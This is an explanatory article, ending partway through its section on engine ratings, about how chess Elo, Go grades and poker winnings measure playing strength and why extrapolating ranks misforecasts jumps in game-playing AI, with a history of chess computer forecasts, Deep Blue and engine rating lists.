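# Why extrapolating skill ranks misforecasts sudden jumps in game-playing AI: the records of chess, Go and poker

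## How playing strength is measured and what counts as a jump

Researchers have used games to measure artificial intelligence since the field began, because games have fixed rules, clear results and many human players to compare a program with. In 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, and within a year programs were also beating professionals at two-player no-limit poker. Researchers and players had been forecasting such events for decades, usually by plotting the rank or rating of the best program against the year, drawing a line through the points and reading off the date at which the line reached the best human. This worked well in chess, but in Go it often gave a date years too late, and AlphaGo's victory looked to many people like a sudden jump.

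A rank gives a player's place in an order. For example, the third-ranked player is better than the fourth. Extending a line through ranks also assumes that the steps between them are equally large, and a list of ranks contains no evidence about that.

### Order and spacing

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which transformations of their numbers lose no information. On an ordinal scale, the numbers give only the order of things, so any strictly increasing transformation is allowed, such as taking logarithms or square roots, or stretching the top half and leaving the bottom alone. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, so far fewer transformations are allowed. In Narens's (1981) exact definition, if φ is one proper assignment of numbers on an interval scale, the others all have the form rφ + s, where r is positive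 and s is any number (Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way). A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so only the multiples rφ are allowed.

The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is an ordinal scale. It ranks minerals by which ones scratch which, but doesn't show how much harder one mineral is than the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* points out that other hardness tests do allow a ratio scale. A record of who beats whom also ranks players, but a weaker player sometimes beats a stronger one, whereas diamond always scratches quartz. How often the weaker player wins gives information about the difference in strength between the two.

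### Elo ratings

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, built a rating system on that information for the United States Chess Federation, and the world federation, FIDE, took it over around 1970. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, reduces the system to a single axiom: a given difference in rating corresponds to a given share of the points in a series of games. A win counts one point and a draw half a point. The usual curve is

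expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's own rating minus the opponent's. Equal players expect 50%. For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 gives 76%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 400 points 91% and 800 points 99%. Real results fall slightly short of the curve. According to Regan, players with a 200-point lead score a little under 75%, because the ratings themselves are uncertain. On the FIDE scale 2200 is roughly the level of a master and 2500 that of a grandmaster, very few people have ever passed 2800, and the best programs are far above 3000.

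An Elo rating is a rescaled logarithm of a player's strength in the Bradley-Terry model. In that model, each player has a positive strength γ, and player A beats player B with probability γA/(γA + γB), so A's odds of winning are γA/γB. If the rating is defined as R = 400 × log10(γ) plus any constant, the odds become 10^((RA − RB)/400), and converting them to a probability gives the Elo formula. The base of 10 and the divisor of 400 are conventions. *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020* (gennan, 2020) gives the same relation with natural logarithms; gennan is the forum handle of Dave de Vos, who did the statistics for the European Go Federation's rating commission.

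A straight line in Elo means exponential growth in winning odds. Suppose a program starts 800 points below the champion and gains 40 points a year. Its odds against the champion start at 1 to 100 and grow by a factor of 10^0.1, or about 26%, each year. They reach 1 to 10 after ten years and are even after twenty. Its expected score rises only from 1% to 9% in the first ten years, but from 24% to 76% between years 15 and 25. A plot of its match scores would therefore show a long period of hopelessness followed by a fairly quick takeover, even though its Elo rose in a straight line.

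Elo can reasonably be treated as an interval scale, since a gap of 200 points is supposed to mean the same expected score at every level, but only as far as its model holds. Labelle (2016), in *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, shows how the choice of curve affects the prediction. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, with no draws. A should then beat C 94.1% of the time on the logistic curve above, and 95.4% on the normal curve, which was apparently Elo's first choice. The two curves diverge further as the gap grows, so the choice matters most for a program far above everyone it has played. Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* also notes that the model assumes every player's performance varies by the same amount, while stronger players may well be steadier.

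The zero point is also arbitrary. Pratesi, in *The Go Ranking System of Arpad Elo*, describes every Elo scale as open-ended and floating, with meaning only in the differences between ratings, and those differences hold only within the pool of players who actually meet. A perfect record is also hard to rate. The Go server KGS calculates the rank that makes all of a player's results most probable, but KGS's *Rating System Math* notes that this rank is infinite for a player with no losses. The server then substitutes an estimate based on the player's strongest win. Sixty wins in a row against professionals would establish a minimum for a program's strength but no maximum. Draws and the rating ceiling also complicate Elo, and both matter a great deal for chess engines.

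Federations also rescale their ratings occasionally. In March 2024, after years of deflation, FIDE changed every rating between 1000 and 2000 by the rule new = 0.6 × old + 800. This kept the players in the same order but narrowed the gaps between them. Two players rated 1400 and 1600 moved to 1640 and 1760, which lowered the stronger player's expected score against the other from 76% to 67%. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) shows how far the old ratings had drifted before the change. To make games from different years comparable, it adjusts a 1500 rating from January 2008 to about 1611 and a 1500 rating from January 2024 to about 1722, so the same rating meant a clearly stronger player at the later date. A trend fitted to the unadjusted ratings would therefore have mixed players' progress with drift in the scale.

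### Go grades and handicap stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. Beginners start at around 30 kyu and move down to 1 kyu as they improve. The next grade is 1 dan, and amateur grades then rise to 7 dan. The difference between two players' grades is roughly the number of handicap stones, or free moves at the start, that the weaker player needs for an even game. For example, a 3 dan who gives a 1 dan two stones should win about half their games.

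This gives Go grades a unit of their own, which the Mohs scale lacks, though the unit is somewhat uneven. A contributor to the *Forum for Elo Rating* on the Go wiki Sensei's Library pointed out that the first step of handicap (playing first, without the usual compensation to the second player) is worth only half a move, while each later step is worth a whole one. The operators of KGS also concede that large handicaps probably do not add up linearly. But gennan reports from preliminary European statistics that handicaps match the gaps between grades quite well, with an average error not much above one grade. Amateur grades measured in stones therefore come fairly close to an interval scale.

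Go grades are not equally spaced in winning chances. De Vos (2020), in *ELO width of Tygem ranks*, analysed about a million European tournament games from 1996 to 2019 and estimated how many Elo points separate neighbouring grades. The table compares his results with the winning chances used in the official European rating formula until 2021. The European Go Database still documents that formula. Its designers had little data in the 1990s, so their values were closer to an informed guess.

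| Grade | Elo points per grade, observed | Stronger player's chance one grade apart, observed | The same chance, as assumed until 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 kyu | 50 | 57% | 65% |
| 4 kyu | 60 | 58% | 70% |
| 1 kyu | 80 | 61% | 72% |
| 1 dan | 100 | 64% | 73% |
| 3 dan | 120 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 dan | 150 | 70% | 78% |
| 7 dan | 200 | 76% | 81% |

The chances in both columns rise with level. The usual explanation, given by the European Go Database, is that strong players are more consistent and so turn the same advantage into a win more often. In the observed figures, the six grades from 13 kyu to 7 kyu span some 300 to 360 Elo points, while the six from 1 dan to 7 dan span 785. A program that gained a steady 100 Elo a year would cross the lower range in under four years but need almost eight to cross the upper one, so its progress would appear to slow on a chart of grades. A program that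 gained one grade a year would gain Elo at an increasing rate.

It is still unclear how steep the change is. The European Go Federation's *Rating System Commission* (2020) put the weaker player's chance at 5 dan at around 20%, while de Vos's regression gives 30%. Labelle collected other estimates of the value of one stone, which range from about 50 Elo on one popular server to about 300 among professionals, though he calls the latter a bold extrapolation. He considers the American Go Association's constant of roughly 270 points per stone clearly too high for weak players. The observed figures may also be skewed, because upsets look more common than they are if many players have the wrong rating. A participant in the forum discussion *New EGF algorithm implemented* gave an example in which weaker players win 20% of games against opponents rated 200 points higher. If a fifth of those pairs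 are actually equally strong, weaker players win only 12.5% of the remaining games. The same person then simulated ordinary random fluctuation in ratings and found its effect negligible, though systematically misrated players could still distort the results of lopsided pairings. These uncertainties don't threaten the basic pattern, which all the rank-dependent estimates share.

The commission's interim formula shows how much the two scales can diverge at the top. It amounts to a Bradley-Terry strength proportional to (3200 − rating)^(−6). With 100 rating points to a grade, one grade is worth 99 Elo at 1 dan and 233 at 7 dan. Strength becomes infinite at 3200 points, five grades above 7 dan. That limit comes from a curve the commission fitted to amateurs, so it isn't an estimate of perfect play. Still, a modest number of stones at the top of the scale could correspond to a very large number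 of Elo points.

Chess has the same feature. In the mid-19th century, players described strength by material odds, the pieces a master could remove at the start and still score evenly. Labelle's fitted curve values one pawn of odds at about 86 Elo at a rating of 1200, 230 at 2200 and 414 at 2800. If chess had kept its old scale, its forecasters would have faced the same problem as Go forecasters.

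Professional Go grades are a worse measure of strength. They run from 1 to 9 dan in steps far smaller than amateur ones, perhaps a quarter to a third of a stone. The European Go Database provisionally places them 30 points apart, so the whole professional range covers 240 points, less than two and a half amateur grades. National associations award the grades as titles under rules that differ by country and can grant several promotions for a single tournament win. Professionals keep their grade even if their play weakens. More than a hundred people hold 9 dan, including reigning champions and players who no longer compete. New 1 dans from China and Korea have also been much stronger since the late 1990s than their predecessors. The significance of a program's win over a 9 dan therefore depends heavily on which 9 dan it beat.

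Amateur grades can also shift without any new games. When the new European formula came into force in April 2021, the administrators recalculated old ratings. The announcement, quoted by jlt and gennan in *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*, gives the example of a 1 kyu whose rating rose from 1992 to 2068, enough to enter tournaments as 1 dan.

### Winnings and exploitability in poker

Poker has no grades of this kind, and luck affects each hand so much that a single hand gives almost no evidence of skill, so researchers average winnings over many hands. The usual unit is the milli-big-blind per game, which is a thousandth of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets, won or lost per hand. In a two-player game, a player who folds every hand immediately loses 750 units a hand on average, because they lose 1,000 when posting the big blind and 500 when posting the small one.

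Winnings have equal units and a true zero, but they describe a pair of players rather than either player alone. A can beat B and B can beat C while A loses to C, as in rock-paper-scissors, and then no single number per player can reproduce the results. Exploitability avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a pool of rivals. It is the average amount a strategy loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. In a two-player zero-sum game, perfect play has zero exploitability, and the rules of the game fix that zero. A program with lower exploitability may still win less from a particular weak opponent than a more exploitable program does, so the two measures can rank programs differently.

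### Jumps in years of progress

The word "jump" needs a definition that works across all these scales. AI Impacts, a research group that has studied the history of technology for clues about AI, measures a jump by how early a result arrived. The rule in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* comes to

jump in years = (observed value − predicted value) / earlier yearly rate

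In an example from AI Impacts, a record stands at 600 units after rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new development reaches 800. The trend predicted 610, so the result is 190 units ahead, or 95 years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts counts jumps of more than ten years as moderate and jumps of a hundred years or more as large. A long standstill followed by a catch-up to the old trend does not count, because the predicted value keeps rising during the standstill.

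Dividing by the earlier rate removes the unit, so ships can be compared with chess programs, but the result depends on what one takes the earlier trend to have been. AI Impacts' researchers use their judgement, normally choosing a straight line or an exponential, and accept a new, faster trend only after two surprising points in a row. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015) reports eleven jumps of between ten and a hundred years in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships on the usual reading, but none of more than ten years if the whole history is treated as a hyperbola. The choice of trend also changes the estimate for the giant steamship *Great Eastern* from about 400 years ahead of its time to 11 or 13. For this reason the group separately marks a jump as robust when a researcher judges that it clearly departs from a well-established trend. Of the 38 trends the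 group examined, 20 contained a jump of at least ten years, though it had picked the trends because they looked likely to contain one.

Measuring a jump in years against a straight-line trend requires only an interval scale, which allows every value x to be replaced by rx + s. That replacement multiplies the formula's numerator and denominator by r, and s cancels, so the jump stays the same. A trend of fixed percentage growth requires a scale with a true zero, because adding 1,000 to every value changes all the percentages. Elo has no true zero, so "the rating grew by 3% a year" has no stable meaning.

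### One record, three shapes

On an ordinal scale, whether progress shows a jump depends on which numbers we choose as labels. Suppose a yearly tournament of programs has had six winners, each stronger than all earlier ones, and we know only this order. Any six increasing numbers can then label the winners. Here are three such sets.

| Labels | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
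|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 30 |

All three sets of labels rank the players in the same order, but the size of the jump in year 6 depends on which set is used. With labels A, progress follows a straight line and there is no jump. With labels B, progress accelerates. An exponential trend predicts year 6 perfectly, while a straight line at the average rate of years 1 to 5 (3.75 a year) predicts 19.75, which makes the result a jump of a little over three years. With labels C, the straight line predicts 6 and the result is 30, a jump of 24 years, which is moderate by AI Impacts' standard. If the result were labelled 106 instead of 30, the jump would be exactly 100 years and would count as large.

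This method works for any record. If the first five labels stay as they are, with an earlier rate of r a year, and the sixth result is given the value (predicted + J × r), the jump is J years by construction. J can be any number greater than −1, since the sixth label must exceed the fifth. The order of the results alone therefore cannot establish a jump or rule one out.

Real scales can't be stretched this freely, and even partial knowledge of the spacing helps. By de Vos's figures, the widest Go grade is about four times as wide as the narrowest. Suppose a program had gained one grade every five years and then gained twelve in a single year. Counted in grades, that is sixty years of progress in one year, a jump of 59 years. If each new grade were only a quarter as wide as the old ones, it would be fifteen years of progress and a jump of 14 years, still above the ten-year threshold. A smaller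 jump might fall below the threshold after the same adjustment. AI Impacts ran a similar check on AlexNet, the image-recognition program that won a well-known competition in 2012. It looked at the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse, and found no jump of more than ten years on any of the three scales, though the trend was based on only two earlier years of competition data.

### Forecasting a date

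One might reply that most people want to know when a program will pass the champion, not how large the jump will be. On any scale that gives stronger players higher numbers, the program is below the champion before that day and above afterwards. Everyone will therefore agree on when it happened and on how many years off a forecast was.

This is right about checking a forecast, but it does not help with making one. At the end of year 5, before the sixth tournament, if a human champion is at 8 on scale A, the same champion is at 128 on scale B, which doubles with each step, and at 80 on scale C, where each step above 5 is 25 units long. A straight line extended at the average rate of the first five years has the program reaching the champion in year 8 on scale A, in about year 35 on scale B and in year 80 on scale C. These forecasts differ even though all three use the same five results and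 the same champion, in the same order.

If a forecaster measures progress by the number of ranked players a program overtakes each year, instead of by a rating scale, the result depends partly on how many players are rated near the program's level. On FIDE's list of July 2015, 5,323 active players had ratings from 2200 to 2299 and only 40 had ratings from 2700 to 2799. A program gaining a steady 100 Elo a year would overtake thousands of players in one year and a few dozen in another.

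Forecasting from how long progress took in another game also requires an assumption about the spacing between ranks. If chess programs took a certain number of years to get from beating masters to beating the champion, one could expect Go programs to take about as long. This forecast uses only the order of the ranks and the dates they were reached, but it assumes that getting from master to champion takes as many years of research in one game as in the other.

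## Chess up to 1997: forecasts from search speed and Elo

Chess forecasters could extrapolate the Elo ratings of the best programs from year to year, or relate rating to the number of positions a machine examined per second and estimate how fast future machines would be. Both methods relied on a regular relation between speed and strength, which comes from how chess programs search.

### How a chess program chooses a move

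A chess program generates every legal move, then every reply to each move, and so on. One move by one player is called a ply. At a certain depth the program stops and applies an evaluation function, a formula that adds up the value of each side's pieces (a pawn is worth 1 and a knight about 3) and includes smaller amounts for things like king safety. It then works backwards from these scores, assuming each player always picks their best move. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) puts the number of legal moves in a typical position at about 38, so each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about 38.

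Alpha-beta pruning greatly reduces the number of positions a program must search, without changing the result. Suppose the program has established that move A leaves it at least a pawn ahead, whatever the opponent does. It then examines one reply to move B and finds that it wins a knight for nothing. Move B is certainly worse than move A, so the program can skip the other replies. Regan explains that if a program examines good moves first, the multiplier for each ply falls to roughly the square root of the number of legal moves, or about 6. An eight-ply search then takes about 1.7 million positions instead of four trillion.

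Programmers noticed in the 1970s that each additional ply added about 200 rating points. A machine that is s times faster can search log(s)/log(6) plies deeper in the same time, so

rating gain = 200 × log(s) / log(6)

Doubling the search speed adds about 77 Elo points, whether the machine goes from 1,000 positions a second to 2,000 or from one million to two million. As machines got exponentially faster, their ratings therefore rose at a roughly steady rate.

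### What an extra ply is worth

Monty Newborn, a computer scientist who organised the early computer chess tournaments, proposed a slightly higher figure in the late 1970s of 100 rating points for each doubling of speed. If searching one ply deeper takes 5.5 times the speed, that comes to about 250 points a ply. Newborn had compared the number of positions that different programs searched in three minutes with their tournament results, but the faster programs may also have been better in other ways.

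Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories removed that problem by having his chess machine, Belle, play against a copy of itself that searched one ply deeper. Searching four plies against three, the deeper version scored 16 points out of 20, equivalent to a 241-point Elo advantage. At five plies against four, it scored 14.5, or 168 Elo. In a second experiment, Thompson and his colleague Joe Condon matched every version from four to nine plies against every other, again over twenty games. The gains kept up with Newborn's rule until a rating of about 2000, then fell short of it.

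*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects the results of these and later experiments. The table lists those that measured the gain per ply for a leading program, with Heinz's own experiment in the last row.

| Published | Program | Depths compared (plies) | Average Elo gain per ply | Games per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 3 to 8 | 246 | 20 |
| 1983 | Belle | 4 to 9 | 217 | 20 |
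| 1990 | Hitech | 4 to 9 | 195 | 16 |
| 1997 | The Turk | 3 to 9 | 200 | 80 |
| 2000 | Fritz 6 | 5 to 12 | 126 | 1,050 to 3,000 |

The older averages agree well, but the individual matches were far too short to show whether the gain was shrinking. By Heinz's formula, a score of 14.5 out of 20 is compatible with a true expected score of 53% to 92%, or a gain of 20 to more than 400 Elo points. Heinz calculated that each match needed at least 1,000 games, and ran 17,150 games in all with the commercial program Fritz 6. He used 2,500 of them to check that the program's prepared openings favoured neither colour.

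Fritz gained 159 rating points when it searched six plies instead of five, and 169 when it searched seven instead of six. After that the gain fell with every ply, down to 84 points from eleven to twelve. Heinz could say with 95% confidence that the gains between 8 and 12 plies were smaller than those between 5 and 7, though not by how much. As depth increased, the deeper version's wins fell from 56% to 36% of games and draws rose from 31% to 52%, but it didn't lose more often. Over all seven steps Fritz gained 880 points, while the rule of 200 points a ply would have given 1,400.

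The Fritz result doesn't translate directly into ratings against people. Games between near-copies of one program may exaggerate or understate the difference a human opponent would notice, and at a given nominal ply, Fritz searched some moves more deeply and others less deeply. A 1997 experiment gave some evidence that depth still mattered. The program Crafty changed its preferred move about 15% to 17% of the time with each new ply between 9 and 14, but the new move needn't have been much better than the old one. If the Fritz result holds more widely, forecasts that assumed a constant gain per ply should have been too early.

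### The forecasts

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, made the best-known early forecast in 1958. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* reproduces their claim that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules excluded it. They had no trend to extend, because programmers had only that year made a machine follow all the rules of chess. Programs took another eight years to reach the level of an average tournament player.

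In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, was at a party in Edinburgh with John McCarthy, a founder of AI research. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) recounts that McCarthy lost a friendly game and remarked that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet £500 that none would, and McCarthy and their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took half each. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalled earning £895 a year at the time. He had easily beaten one of the existing programs a few weeks earlier and thought McCarthy didn't realise how difficult chess was. Levy relied on his judgement of chess, without any measurements, and he was right. In 1978 he beat the best program, Chess 4.7, by 3.5 to 1.5. He lost one game, after deliberately choosing a risky opening to see what would happen.

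The same kind of judgement misled him about the longer term. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* quotes his 1973 opinion that no program would become an International Master before the turn of the century, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. By 1979 he was certain that a computer would become champion, because he expected machines to get at least a hundred thousand times faster within a decade.

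Levy (1986) switched to a measured trend in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, an article for the journal of the International Computer Chess Association. He calculated each program's performance rating in major events against people, plotted the ratings by year and fitted a straight line. By his later account, extending the line gave 1997 as the year a program would beat the world champion in a match.

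There is some doubt about that date. According to a summary of Levy and Newborn's 1991 book in the Usenet discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), the 1986 extrapolation gave 1994 as the year a program would reach champion level. The two dates may refer to different milestones. Ratings given by Hsu and colleagues allow a rough repeat of the extrapolation. Programs were at about 1500 in 1966, 2000 in 1979 and 2200 in 1983 on the American scale, a gain of 41 points a year over the whole period and 50 a year after 1979. If the champion is at 2900 on this scale, the slower rate gives the year 2000 and the faster one 1997. At 50 points a year, a three-year disagreement between forecasts amounts to only 150 points, about the gap Levy remembered between American and international ratings.

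Levy doesn't seem to have trusted his own trend line. At the 1989 world computer championship, 43 computer scientists and strong players were asked when a program would beat the world champion. The median answer was around 2000, and the mean, excluding those who said "never", was 2005. Levy answered 2014.

In 1990 two groups at Carnegie Mellon University drew opposite conclusions from measurements of search depth. Feng-hsiung Hsu and his colleagues had built Deep Thought, which examined 750,000 positions a second and had recently performed at a rating above 2600. They planned a successor more than a thousand times faster. A thousandfold speedup adds about 3.9 plies, or 770 points by the formula above. They expected the new machine to reach 3400, some 500 points above Kasparov's record, and thought it might beat him as soon as 1992. Hans Berliner's group, which had built the rival machine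 Hitech, ran the self-play experiment in the table above and saw possible signs of diminishing returns from six plies. Regan quotes their conclusion that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future.

Other experts based their forecasts on weaknesses they saw in the programs. In a panel discussion, *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), Jonathan Schaeffer argued that conventional methods would fail to beat the champion for a long time, since it was easy to set up positions that a program would misplay even if it ran a thousand times faster. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the former world champion program Cray Blitz, had predicted 2000 in the 1989 survey. By 1993 he had moved his forecast to 2010–2020, because he had spent a couple of years failing to teach his program when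 a lone advanced pawn is a strength and when it is a liability. This is a real difficulty, but Hyatt had no way to convert it into rating points or years.

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Simon and Newell | Computer champion by 1968 | No measured trend | 29 years too early |
| 1968 | Levy | No program beats him by 1978 | Judgement of existing programs | Correct |
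| 1973 | Levy | No International Master program before 2000 | Judgement | Deep Thought was stronger than that by 1988 |
| 1986 | Levy | Champion loses a match in 1997 (or 1994) | Ratings plotted by year | Correct, or three years too early |
| 1990 | Deep Thought team | Perhaps 1992 | Rating gain from speed, plus a building schedule | Five years too early |
| 1990 | Berliner's group | Not in the foreseeable future by deeper search alone | Self-play at different depths | Too pessimistic, though Deep Blue also gained knowledge |
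| 1991 | Schaeffer | Not for a long time | Known weaknesses | Six years later |
| 1993 | Hyatt | 2010–2020 | Known weaknesses | At least 13 years too late |

Three of these forecasts used measurements, and only one of the three gave a good date. Measuring something was evidently not enough.

### Deep Blue's result on both lines

Deep Thought's successor, Deep Blue, lost to Kasparov by 4 to 2 in February 1996 and beat him by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997. The 1997 version examined 200 million positions a second (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997, *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*). The team had hoped to reach five times that speed five years earlier. Much of the error in their predicted date therefore came from the time it took to build the machine.

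After the match, Levy (1997) compared the old predictions with two extrapolations, one based on positions per second and the other on rating gain per year. He concluded that Deep Blue was among the world's top four players, along with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand.

By a rough calculation, extrapolating from search speed put Deep Blue's rating roughly 300 points too high, while extrapolating the yearly rating trend came close. Deep Blue was about 270 times faster than Deep Thought. At 200 points a ply, that speedup should have added some 620 points and brought Deep Blue to about 3220. The rating trend was about 50 points a year from 1979 to 1990, when Deep Thought's official American rating was 2552. Continuing at that rate gives 2900 in 1997. With Kasparov at 2900 on the same scale, Deep Blue's score in the 1997 match corresponds to about 2960, and its score over both matches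 to about 2870.

Deep Blue was not a sudden jump in computer chess ratings. *ROBOT* (Moravec, 1998) shows these ratings rising steadily from 800 in 1956 to just over 2700 in 1997. Regan points out that on a related chart by Moravec, Deep Blue is below the line through the earlier machines.

We can't tell from the two Deep Blue matches how much of the improvement came from speed. Simon and Munakata argued that most of the progress between 1996 and 1997 came from chess knowledge, since the machine had only doubled its speed and so gained a fraction of a ply. The grandmasters who watched did see a change in how it played. But by the old rule, half a ply would be worth up to 100 Elo points. The difference between the two match scores is about 180 points, and that figure has a large margin of error because each match had only six games.

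### Why the yearly trend held

Programs earned ratings by playing against people, which put them on the same scale as the champion. But Regan counts only a few hundred serious games between humans and computers in forty years, and at most a dozen for any one version of a major machine. Still, Levy's line drew on many machines over nearly two decades, so one lucky tournament could not change its slope much. He also used the programs' best performances, which tend to overstate their normal strength. This may have helped his forecast, because a first victory over the champion is also likely to be an unusually good performance.

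The target was also within the range of ratings that human players already held, although a forecaster in 1986 had to extend the trend line for programs by several hundred points to reach it. No player had ever been rated near the 3400 that the Deep Thought team projected.

The basic method also stayed the same. From the 1970s on, the leading programs all used deep alpha-beta search, with better evaluation and more selective extensions added over time. McCarthy had expected to win his bet with a program that reasoned more like a person. When he paid Levy, he said he didn't mind losing, because the progress had come from brute force. A different method could have changed the rate of improvement at any point, and no one could have predicted the change from the earlier ratings.

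Faster hardware was the main source of the gains, but its contribution was less regular than the straight line suggests. Moravec reports a ten-millionfold increase over forty years in the number of move sequences that machines could explore, which is about 23 doublings, or one every 21 months. Hitech searched 120,000 positions a second and passed 2400 in 1988. Nine years later Deep Blue was almost 1,700 times faster, which is nearly eleven doublings, or more than one a year. It was only about 500 points stronger, so each doubling had added around 50 points, half of what Newborn's rule predicted. These are rough figures for very different machines, but they suggest that specially designed chips made speed double more often while each doubling added fewer rating points. The two changes partly cancelled out and kept the yearly rating gain close to its old rate, which no forecaster in 1986 could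 have counted on.

### How much was luck

A computer's first match win over the world champion could easily have come later than 1997. Kasparov won the first game of that year's match against Deep Blue and resigned the second in a position that analysts later found to be a draw. The next three games were drawn, and he lost the last after playing two well-known opening moves in the wrong order. If he had drawn the second game and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

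A six-game match is also a weak test of who is stronger. If half the games end in draws, as they did in 1997, a machine as strong as the champion wins the match 39% of the time, one that is 50 Elo points weaker wins 21% of the time, and one that is 100 points weaker wins 9% of the time. Levy believed that Kasparov was slightly stronger than Deep Blue even in 1997. Regan's estimates, based on the quality of the moves in that match, rate Deep Blue higher, at 2850 to Kasparov's 2585. But the margins of error are 190 and 260 points, and the method gives higher ratings to moves that resemble those of another chess program.

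Dozens of experts named years from 1994 onwards, so someone was likely to be right. Levy alone had at least two dates on record, and in 1997 he expected Kasparov to win because he had spent years watching people predict faster progress than occurred. His extrapolation still deserves more credit than a lucky guess, because it followed from a stated method and ratings continued to rise at about the rate he had measured.

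That steady rise also limits how much the match could have distorted the date. At 50 points a year, a machine 100 points behind the champion needs two more years to catch up, provided someone keeps improving it. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* uses a stricter test, the year the highest machine rating passed the highest human rating. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list that happened in 2006, long after IBM had retired Deep Blue. By that standard Levy's forecast was nine years early and the median answer in the 1989 survey six.

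## Chess engines since 1997: hardware changes, draws and the rating ceiling

The Swedish list is the longest regular record of the strength of chess programs, or engines. From 1984 to 2023 the association played thousands of games between engines at tournament speed, on standard home computers that it replaced every few years. The top rating rose from 1631 in 1984 to 3502 in 2018. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* compared the year-end leaders with a straight line and found no jump worth ten or more years of progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, was worth four years.

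### The jump of 2008

At the end of 2007, Rybka 2.3.1 led the list with 2935 points. A year later, Deep Rybka 3 led with 3238. The top rating had risen by about 57 points a year since 1984, so extending that trend would have given about 2992. Deep Rybka 3's rating was 246 points higher, equal to a little over four years of progress at the earlier rate.

But the association had also changed its test computers in 2008. The new ones had twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, reports that the average program on the list gained 120 points at the changeover. Two other rating lists, CCRL and CEGT, kept the same hardware that year and still showed a large rise when Rybka 3 arrived. Their rise was roughly 120 points smaller than the Swedish one, which leaves about 180 points of the Swedish rise attributable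 to the new program. Regan (2014), in *The New Chess World Champion*, gives part of the credit to the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who tuned Rybka's evaluation function by testing changes in actual play.

The old computers had been in use since 2001, and over the next six years the top rating rose by only 38 points a year. Gains that owners of newer computers already had were missing from the list until 2008, when they were all added at once. Spreading the 120 points evenly over the seven years raises the earlier rate to about 55 points a year and reduces the 2008 jump to two and a half years' worth of progress. The top rating then stopped rising, and at the end of 2012 it was 3221, almost exactly where the trend up to 2007 would have put it.

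Changes in rating methods can also look like progress or decline. In early 2012, all the top engines on CEGT's list lost around 200 points at once, although the engines had not become weaker. Grace took this as a sign that CEGT had adjusted its method.

### How draws compress ratings

The better engines get, the more often they draw with each other. Each draw pulls the score towards 50% and the rating gap towards zero. An engine that wins 10% of its games and draws the other 90% scores 55%, and its lead is

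400 × log10(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 35 points.

If it wins 2% and draws 98%, the lead is only 7 points, even though it never loses.

Draws also shrink the rating gap when the weaker engine wins occasionally. If one engine wins five games for every one it loses, it leads by 280 Elo points when no games are drawn, 120 when half are drawn, and 23 when 90% are drawn.

Ed Schröder's *Experiments*, which uses large game databases, gives a draw rate of 44% for quick CCRL games at the 2800 level and 67% at the 3400 level. With ten times as much thinking time, the rate at 3400 rose to 85%, though from only 203 games. In five finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which uses very powerful computers, the rate was 89%. Human grandmasters draw about half their games, and this hardly changes between ratings of 2500 and 2700, so forecasters who looked only at human games would have had little warning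 that draws become more common as engines get stronger.

One remedy is to leave draws out of the rating. Kaufman (2021), in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, calls this system WILO, for wins and losses. Stockfish's developers consider a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws a convincing victory. The winner's lead is 60 points in Elo, but 391 if only the 21 decisive games count. The larger lead is much less certain, because one more loss would lower it by about 70 points.

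Another remedy is to start games from positions that already favour one side. Each pair of engines plays such a position twice, with colours reversed. The stronger engine can then win with the better side and draw with the worse one, which gives it 75% of the points and a rating lead of 191. From a balanced position it might have drawn both games. But a lead of 191 is a kind of plateau, because the engine can exceed it only by winning some games from the worse side.

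The Stockfish project's *Useful data* shows how much the choice of openings affects the Elo gap between two engines. In games of about a minute a side, Stockfish 17 played 35,840 pairs of games against Stockfish 14 from fairly balanced openings. It won 13,475 pairs and lost 131, a ratio of about 100 to 1, but its Elo lead was only 72 points. From unbalanced openings, its lead was 164 points.

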